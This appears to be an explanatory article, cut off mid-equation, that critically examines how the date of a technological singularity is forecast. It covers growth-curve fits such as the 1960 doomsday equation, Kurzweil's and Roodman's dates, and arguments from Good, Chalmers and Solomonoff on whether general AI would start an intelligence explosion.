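# Would general AI trigger a singularity, and how far could its arrival shift the predicted date?

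## What a singularity forecast predicts

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for people to follow or predict. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann discussed whether accelerating progress was leading to a break in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word its present use in the 1980s and made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He meant a point past which people would have to discard their existing models of the world, and he expected it between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 and predicted the singularity for 2045.

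People forecast the date of the singularity in two ways. Some make a trend-based forecast by fitting a curve to past values of a quantity such as computing power or world output, then extending the curve. Others name an event that has to come first, called a trigger, and count forward from it. The usual trigger is general AI (also AGI, for artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Both methods can produce the same year, in which case the difference between them becomes apparent only if general AI is late.

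Loose use of the word "singularity" makes this even harder to see. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By December he was saying that people were "on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026). The word probably had no fixed meaning in either remark, since taken literally they put the event further away after five months of fast progress. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, prefers "the foothills of the singularity", a phrase that appears in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The same article noted that no company had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors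 with minimal human guidance.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, judged Altman's July remark by Vinge's definition and rejected it. They argued that a language model cannot make itself smarter, because its internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, and that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other. The first argument does not rule out Vinge's runaway, which needs machines that help to build the next machines, because a model can do that without altering itself. Their observation that people still start every round of training and engineering counts more heavily against Altman.

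### Singularity, general AI, intelligence explosion, take-off

A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a formula gives an infinite value. It has little in common with a technological singularity except the name. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the technological term, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Only one of the nine involves infinite progress in finite time, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Some critics have nevertheless dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because of the shared name. Sandberg replied that theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which physicists read as marking the limit of where the theory applies.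 An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that something outside the model will take over before the date arrives.

Some authors keep the strict sense. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defined a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and added that the laws of physics will likely prevent one. He used "intelligence explosion" for the less extreme possibility that intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level.

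An intelligence explosion is a large speed-up of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, so that years of advances take months or less. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design better ones still. An intelligence explosion is a mechanism, and a singularity is one possible result. But Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite, and many writers on AI have followed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three versions of this feedback loop. The first needs only better software, the second also needs better chip designs, and the third needs more chip factories as well. Factories take the longest to build, so an explosion that depended on new ones would be slower.

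General AI is a level of ability, but definitions differ on what that level is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Chalmers required the intelligence of an average human. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Years could separate these levels, so a forecast that counts from the arrival of general AI has an imprecise starting point unless the forecaster says which level is meant. Reaching the chosen level also wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. If human-level systems cost more to run than human researchers do, they could exist for some time and change the pace of research very little.

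Take-off is the period between the trigger and AI far beyond human ability. The entry *Intelligence explosion* on the forum LessWrong distinguishes a "hard" take-off from a "soft" one only by speed. Estimates of that speed vary widely. Chalmers allowed decades for each of two steps, from human-level AI to AI+ (beyond human level) and from AI+ to AI++ (far beyond it). He called that conservative and thought years a reasonable guess, and he noted that some people would say days for the last step.

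### Three schools that share a word

*Three Major Singularity Schools*, a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), gives the clearest account of how these ideas became confused with one another. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that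 future, because one would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

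The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. On the strong intelligence explosion view, the forecaster's figures are far too low, because once machines do the design work, progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. On the strong event horizon view, the forecaster should not produce figures at all. These two views also conflict with each other, because saying that intelligence will keep increasing until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about a period that supposedly can't be predicted.

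Vinge's essay draws on every school. Its window of 2005 to 2030 rests largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, an argument from accelerating change. It then describes Good's intelligence explosion and concludes that the world beyond is unknowable, which is the event horizon view. The schools lead to different ways of dating the singularity. Accelerating change produces forecasts based on trends. An intelligence explosion and an event horizon both need a trigger, though anyone who holds the strong version of the event horizon view has no grounds for saying how long take-off will last.

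### Why an exponential curve has no singular date

People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", which is seriously misleading in this subject. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week. This growth is exponential because the doubling time stays fixed. Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and take ten years to reach 2.

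| Growth from | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 to 4 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 4 to 8 | 40 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 to 16 | 80 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| 1 to 16 in all | 150 years | 40 years | 18.75 years |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | after 20 years |

The hyperbolic column has an end date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. In the exponential column, every doubling takes ten years, so there is no end date. After *t* years the exponential quantity is 2^(t/10), which is finite for any *t*. The hyperbolic quantity is 20/(20 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 20.

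Sandberg gave a general equation for a stock of knowledge X that feeds its own growth, dX/dt = gX^φ, where *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. Growth is exponential when φ = 1, but if φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbolic column shows the case φ = 2. Some economists have ruled out values above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thought that too hasty, because a model can describe the present well and stop applying only near that date.

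An exponential curve gives a date for the singularity only if the forecaster chooses a threshold. If the singularity begins when the quantity in the table has grown a thousandfold, the exponential curve gets there after about 100 years. A millionfold threshold moves the date to about 200 years. The hyperbolic curve passes both thresholds within the last few days of its twentieth year. An exponential date therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold, and that choice needs a justification. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date of this kind, because in the equations that Sandberg attributed to Kurzweil, the growth rate itself grows but the quantity stays finite at every date. Roodman's 2047 is close to Kurzweil's date but has a different meaning. It is the median year in which Roodman's curve for world output reaches infinity, a result Roodman regarded as impossible if taken literally.

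A trigger can also produce a hyperbolic curve where none existed before. In the standard illustration, from a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI of human ability does the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. With human researchers, the same assumption gives ordinary exponential growth and no end date, because people do not speed up along with their computers.

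### If general AI is twenty years late

Suppose two forecasters both predict a singularity in 2045. One has extended a curve until it crosses some threshold or rises off the top of the chart. The other expects general AI in 2035 and allows ten years for take-off. Now suppose general AI does not arrive until 2055.

If general AI arrives two decades late and take-off still lasts ten years, a forecaster who expects general AI to trigger the singularity would move the date to 2065. But the length of take-off may depend on conditions at the start. Sandberg describes a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff that measures time from the point when machines come near to human problem-solving ability. It reaches a mathematical singularity in under five years if spending on AI is high, and in about 21 years if spending is a hundredth of that. A world that reaches general AI two decades late might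 have more money and computers to devote to it, which could shorten take-off.

The curve-fitter's calculation doesn't include general AI, so the predicted date formally stays at 2045, ten years before machines can do what people do. That date is defensible if the measured quantity has stayed on the curve. Otherwise, the delay is evidence that the curve has bent, and the curve-fitter should fit a new one. The curve may also have depended on general AI all along. Slate Star Codex's blog post *1960* argues that the world economy grew hyperbolically only while more output led to more people and hence more inventors, and that this ended around 1960. AI could restore the link by letting money buy researchers. If that is right, anyone who extends the old curve is assuming, without saying so, that general AI will trigger the singularity.

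A singularity forecast should depend on the role general AI plays. If an intelligence explosion can't begin without general AI, and general AI arrives in 2055, then 2055 is the earliest the explosion could start. Vinge did not think general AI was necessary. Vinge thought the essential thing was superhuman intelligence, which could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. Vinge even thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building pure AI. On that view, a singularity could still begin by another route if general AI came late.

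General AI may instead be sufficient for a singularity, so that an intelligence explosion follows once it exists. Chalmers's argument has this form, though he allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Sufficiency alone implies that the singularity comes no later than the arrival of general AI plus the length of take-off, and possibly sooner by another route. A delay in general AI therefore makes the latest possible date later, but may not change when the singularity happens. The singularity's date depends on when general AI arrives only if general AI is both necessary and sufficient. In that case, a twenty-year delay in general AI postpones the singularity by twenty years, plus or minus any change in the length of take-off.

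General AI may instead be just one point on a smooth rise in AI capability. Everitt and colleagues list a supporting objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asks why the human level should be the critical one, though they did not find it conclusive. If the objection is sound, the late arrival of general AI would not itself delay the singularity, but it could be evidence of how fast AI is improving, depending on why it was late. If research has gone more slowly than expected, the singularity will probably be late as well. If people have merely raised the standard for calling a system general, the predicted date of the singularity should not change.

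## Dates taken from long-run growth curves

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster first chooses a quantity with a long record, such as world population, world output or computing power per dollar. The forecaster then picks a type of function and adjusts its constants to fit the record as closely as possible. In a hyperbolic function, one of those constants is the year in which the quantity becomes infinite, so the fit gives the date directly. An exponential function has no such year, so the forecaster must also choose a threshold for the quantity to reach. Finally, the forecaster estimates the error, which is how far the date could move if the figures in the record were somewhat different. The usual calculation assumes that the function is the right one and that the quantity will keep following it.

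### The doomsday equation of 1960

The most famous date of this kind, Friday 13 November 2026, came from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, checked them for independence, and fitted the function

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. The authors fitted the three constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. They obtained K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a stated error of ±5.50 years for t₀. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve.

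Because k is close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so each doubling uses up half the remaining time. (The original paper gives this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the doubling time falls from about 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and half a year at the end of 2025.

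| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | about 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion | 114% |

For three decades, world population totals seemed to support the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups, including a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. But the yearly growth rate had peaked at about 2 percent in the 1960s, and under the formula it should have kept rising. The rate fell behind in the 1970s but the totals did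 not until the 1990s, so anyone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure about twenty years late.

The current population refutes the equation. Even with a singular year of 2032, the latest within the 5.5-year error, and the other constants unchanged, the equation would put about 33 billion people on Earth now, four times the actual number. An uneventful 13 November does not by itself refute the equation, because the error puts the singular year anywhere from 2021 to 2032.

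The authors presented their forecast as a short step. It extended the record by only 4 percent, and they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The step is short in calendar years, but it is long when measured in doublings. The curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, more than three times between 1958 and 2020, and infinitely many times between 2020 and the predicted date.

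### Prediction, warning or joke

People still disagree about whether von Foerster and his co-authors meant the prediction seriously. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had reached the date with "earnest and scholarly equations". *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, October 2026) judged the estimate "dead wrong". *Science* returned to the subject in 2026 with an article by Javier Birchenall, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) objected that Birchenall had missed the humour. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, wrote that von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself, and to press people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it.

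Two academics whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed lean the same way. The historian Alan MacEachern doubted that the authors expected humanity to end that day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke. (The fit does point to mid-November, since 0.87 of a year ends there, but only to within five and a half years.)

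The 1960 text contains evidence both for and against reading its date as a serious prediction. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The authors also ran the curve backwards for fun and found that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Yet they wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations. They most likely meant the forecast as a warning. They closed by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold population level, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half that of 1960, according to Shendruk, so the condition behind the date failed in much the way the authors had hoped.

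### More people, more ideas, more people

Crowding slows population growth in most species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues rejected this curve for human beings. They argued that people communicate and can therefore form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. Extra members strengthen the coalition, so growth per head rises with population. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, similarly contrasts humans with bacteria, which multiply exponentially under ideal conditions but cannot think of ways to improve those conditions.

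The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of technology in 1993. A larger population contains more potential inventors, Kremer reasoned in a passage that Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, quotes, and an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. The simplest version needs two assumptions. First, population rises to whatever level technology can support, so the two grow in proportion. Second, everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, so the percentage growth of technology is proportional to the number of people. Together they make the percentage growth of population proportional to population itself:

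dN/dt = cN²

Sandberg's equation for knowledge takes this form when φ = 2, and its solution is a hyperbola. If *c* is 1 divided by 179 billion, a population of 3 billion grows by 1.7 percent a year and a population of 6 billion by 3.4 percent.

The second assumption is crude. Classical Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy produced far more inventions than their populations would suggest, while much larger regions produced few. It may be good enough when averaged over millennia. The first assumption failed after the 1960s. Technology kept improving and could have supported far more births, but people used it to become richer and had fewer children. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for that choice. More researchers may still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to more people, which is why Slate Star Codex looked to AI labour to replace the missing people.

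### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases his dates on trends in computing, which falling birth rates don't directly affect. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. His main evidence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy. He tracked this figure through the twentieth century across five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Over that period, its doubling time fell from about three years to about one.

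Kurzweil drew two dates from the trend. He expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. That forecast depends on software as well as hardware, and in 2005 he expected much of the software to come from scanning and copying the workings of the brain.

Kurzweil dated the singularity itself to 2045. He put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all human brains together at about 10²⁶. If the trend continues, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year, which is the level he took to mark the singularity. There is no basis in the data for choosing a billion. If he had chosen a million instead, with one doubling a year, the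 date would be 2035.

### World output gives 2005 or 2047

Roodman's model of world output uses estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE and treats errors more realistically than the 1960 fit did. Least squares treats each gap between curve and data as independent, but a plague or a war leaves the world poorer for generations, so one shock affects many later figures. Roodman included random shocks in the growth equation and simulated many possible futures. His date of 2047 is the median of the years in which those futures reach a singularity. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, an explosion of output could end in a collapse.

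Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, had earlier fitted a hyperbolic curve to other estimates of world output and found that it reached infinity in 2005. In 1976, Rein Taagepera had arrived at the same year using the figures then available. Korotayev estimates that world output stopped growing hyperbolically around 1973, at about the same time as population.

The difference between 2005 and 2047 is probably partly due to those slower decades, which Roodman's data include. Refitting the curve after a period of slow growth gives a later date for the singularity. A forecaster who refits after every slow decade can therefore keep the singularity some decades away indefinitely, and the curve will still pass close to most of the historical data.

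### Korotayev's refit of the milestones

Besides the computing trend, Kurzweil published charts of milestones, from the formation of the galaxy to the sequencing of the human genome, in which the gap between milestones keeps getting shorter. He called the pattern exponential. Korotayev showed that it is hyperbolic, which means the curve goes to infinity in a specific year, and that Kurzweil had not calculated that year.

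The data for the chart that Korotayev refitted came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Geneva, who had listed 27 milestones. For each one, Korotayev divided 1 by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an exponent so close to 1 that he dropped it. In the year 29, two thousand years before the singular date, this means about one milestone per thousand years. In 1829 it means one per century. Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, and obtained 1.886 on top and 2027 below. Each curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. The two lists have only one entry with the same name and date, and their compilers had no source in common.

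A bias toward recent events would produce much the same curve. Suppose someone in the year 2000 lists milestones so that each is half as old as the one before. The gap after each milestone is then half its age, so the rate of milestones is 2 divided by the age. This is Korotayev's equation, including the constant, with 2000 as the singular year. Modis and Panov worked independently, but both wrote in the early 2000s and knew the twentieth century in more detail than the Stone Age. Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about the choice and dating of the milestones, and took the two lists seriously only when their fits agreed.

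The closeness of the fit is also weak evidence for the date. Moving the singular year by 30 years changes the predicted rate at the time of the first stone tools by about one part in 70,000. Only the last few entries affect the date much, and they give different years. With Korotayev's constant, the gap between the industrial revolution and modern physics implies a singular year of 2032. The next gap implies 2003, and the one after that 2042. Panov had obtained 2004 from his own list by a different method.

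Korotayev offered a reason to connect the milestones with population. Alexey Fomin calculated that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from one milestone to the next, and that the gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. But any two hyperbolic curves of this kind with the same singular year will show that relationship, so the finding adds little to the agreement in dates that it is supposed to explain.

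Korotayev does not expect a burst of progress in the late 2020s. He reads the singular year as a sign that acceleration is ending, because population stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before that year and has since followed something closer to an S-curve. He believes that technology has begun to slow as well, though the evidence for that is weaker. Neither list of milestones has an entry after 2000, so the lists cannot show whether AI has changed the pace since.

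### Do matching dates make general AI nearly certain?

Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, draw a much bolder conclusion from the same years. They put the probability of general AI by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these dates "surprisingly coincide" with the singular years of the evolutionary curves. They expect a 15- to 20-year era of singularity to follow, in which human evolution could take any of several paths.

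A coincidence supports a forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false. Raising the probability of general AI by 2029 from 50 to 99 percent would require evidence 99 times as likely if general AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The population figures end in 1958 and the milestones before 2000, so fits to those data give 2027 and 2029 whether general AI arrives in 2028 or in 2060. The match is therefore about equally likely either way and should barely change anyone's estimate.

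Akaev and colleagues could answer that the curves and general AI have a common cause, a law of accelerating evolution that has held for four billion years. Old data could then help predict a new event. But population, the best-measured of the three series, stopped following the supposed law half a century ago. Even if the law held, a singular year would indicate only that something has to change. In 2018 Korotayev interpreted it as a slowdown, and a date that fits both a slowdown and the arrival of general AI cannot be strong evidence for either. In the same article he warned against taking the matching dates too seriously, because of "a very high degree of coincidence".

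There is also the matter of which dates get compared. Most of the following come from Korotayev's own survey.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Singular year |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Phases of human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | 2027 |
| Rein Taagepera, 1976 | World output | 2005 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Milestones of evolution | 1981 |
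| Alexander Panov, 2005 | Panov's milestones | 2004 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | 2047 (median) |

The nine dates range from 1921 to 2047. Only three fall in 2027–2029, so citing just those three makes the curves seem to agree more than they do.

A growth curve can be evidence for an event when the quantity it measures helps cause that event. Researchers need computing power to build general AI, so they can use a steady trend in computing power per dollar to estimate roughly when a given amount will become affordable. World output is also relevant, though less directly, because a richer world can pay for more research. The size of the medieval population has no such connection to what AI researchers will achieve by 2029. General AI may well arrive by then, but the reasons for expecting it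 have to come from evidence about AI.

### S-shaped curves fit as well

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones, but Modis thinks they show that the rate of change peaked around 2000 and will now decline, as it does in the second half of an S-shaped curve. He objects to singularity forecasts in general on the grounds that growth in nature normally meets a limit, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like unlimited growth.

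Unlimited growth and growth toward a ceiling look almost the same early on. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years without limit, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, the first reaches 8 after 30 years and the second reaches 7.94. Any real record has errors larger than that difference, so a forecaster at this point cannot tell whether there is a ceiling, let alone where it is. After 100 years the first has reached 1,024 and the second about 506. After 150 years they have reached nearly 33,000 and 970. A good fit to the early data therefore doesn't favor the unlimited curve over the limited one. Von Foerster and colleagues, for example, considered an S-curve for world population, had reasons to reject it and a close fit to the alternative, and turned out to be wrong.

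The objection is weaker against a forecast that needs only part of the curve. In 1960 the doomsday equation implied 5.0 billion people for 1990, and the true figure was about 5.3 billion. A thirty-year forecast within 6 percent is useful, whatever happened later. This defence fails only for the singular year, because a real quantity has to leave the curve before that year.

Kurzweil also answers that the computing trend already consists of S-curves. Each kind of hardware improved quickly and then approached its limits, and a new kind took over before the overall trend had slowed. There have been five kinds so far, and the four transitions between them are some reason to expect another, but they do not guarantee that it will come in time. His 2029 forecast needs a finite and fairly near amount of computing, so it could still be right if growth slowed later, while his 2045 forecast needs sixteen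 more years of growth at an increasing rate. Even the 2029 forecast depends on more than hardware. A machine with the capacity of a brain still needs software that can use it, so general AI could arrive late even if computing grew exactly as Kurzweil's chart predicts.

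## The argument that general AI would start the explosion

A forecaster who treats general AI as a trigger needs a reason to expect one kind of machine to speed up everything that follows, but does not need a long record of growth. The usual reason goes back to I. J. Good.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

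Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good put the argument more briefly. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
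4. Those machines will be better designers still, and they will design further machines.
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

Good left the fourth step unstated. His definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on machine design, which the second step makes critical. A machine that outdid everyone at law, medicine and poetry but could not design machines would not start an explosion.

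Good's argument also starts from an ultraintelligent machine, whereas general AI only matches people. Anyone who estimates the date of an explosion from the arrival of general AI has to show that ultraintelligence would soon follow. Good's reasoning makes an ultraintelligent machine sufficient for an explosion but not necessary. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely that there was no ceiling.

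### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers argued from general AI to ultraintelligence in three premises: people will build AI of human level, AI above human level (AI+) will follow soon after, and AI far above human level (AI++) will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if no defeater, such as a disaster or deliberate prevention, intervenes. In a later reply to critics, he also counted limited resources as defeaters. Someone who expects computing power to run short can therefore accept the argument without expecting an explosion.

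The step from human-level AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, qualifies because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. General AI created by copying brains might not lead directly to anything smarter, though Chalmers expected fast-running copies to help find a method that would.

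The last premise depends on the "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can build a successor that is better by at least the same margin, and enough generations lead to AI++. Otherwise, the process can stall. Chalmers gave the example of a 10 percent improvement that leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These improvements can continue forever without raising intelligence more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

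Chalmers thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article focused on it. A teacher in one of his audiences showed why it matters by adapting Good's argument to schools. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, who would teach better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs separate evidence that machine design is different.

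Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only one ability that a system can use to create systems with more of that ability, and he suggested programming. In principle, the process could start below the human level, although he knew of no clear example of a less intelligent system that could start it.

### When the clock starts

Neither Good nor Chalmers calculated how fast an explosion would go. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did so with two equations:

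dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and the human community alone has size 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at 0.173, so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years.

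The first equation turns money into researchers. The second turns researchers into cheaper computing, which buys more researchers for the same money. With *R* at 0.1, the equations give these results:

| Size of research community | Years since the start | Time to halve computing costs at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1 year |
| 8 | 9.6 | 6 months |
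| 16 | 10.3 | 3 months |
| Infinite | about 11 | none |

The right-hand column contains the series of two years, one year and six months that Yudkowsky later made famous. Hutter calls it "Solomonoff's law", but in Solomonoff's version the number of researchers grows, while in Yudkowsky's the researchers think faster and faster. Only Yudkowsky's version gives the total of four years.

If nobody can buy artificial researchers, *R* is zero. The community then stays at size 1, and computing costs halve every four years indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. Whether the equations produce a mathematical singularity therefore depends on whether AI supplies research labour.

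Solomonoff's starting date depends on both hardware and software. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. The table corresponds to spending $10 million a year from 2025, which would put the infinity around 2036. But the hardware could not do research until someone knew how to program it to think. Solomonoff called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and estimated that it would take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He also did not take the infinity literally, and claimed only that the research community would be at least 100 times as large by the end of the 11 years.

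Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has the same weakness. It depends on hardware, as do all his routes to superhuman intelligence except the biological one. But he warned that the software would probably take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This makes the end of his window less secure than the start.

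Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that AI will soon take over the work of improving AI. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people still direct the process. Klainerman compares this to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot yet assemble a working one. He expects people to keep supplying the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future.

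The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chemists have no working artificial cell to start from, whereas people already do AI research successfully and machines can take over their tasks one at a time. Klainerman's point about new ideas is stronger. Solomonoff himself observed that computing costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving. If AI could refine existing methods but never invent their replacements, an explosion could begin and then stall when those methods reached their limits.

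### Labour that can be copied

Economists have a similar argument, based on Kremer's feedback in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. That feedback broke down once people grew richer and had fewer children. AI could restore it, because AI labour doesn't depend on anyone's decision to have children. Solomonoff noted that training the first very intelligent machine is expensive, but the next one costs very little because people can copy the first machine's memory.

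Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered what happens if AI automates the production of ideas as well as goods, including whether a singularity could follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple version, based on a growth model by Charles Jones, one of the three economists. In that model, technology *A* improves at the rate

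dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

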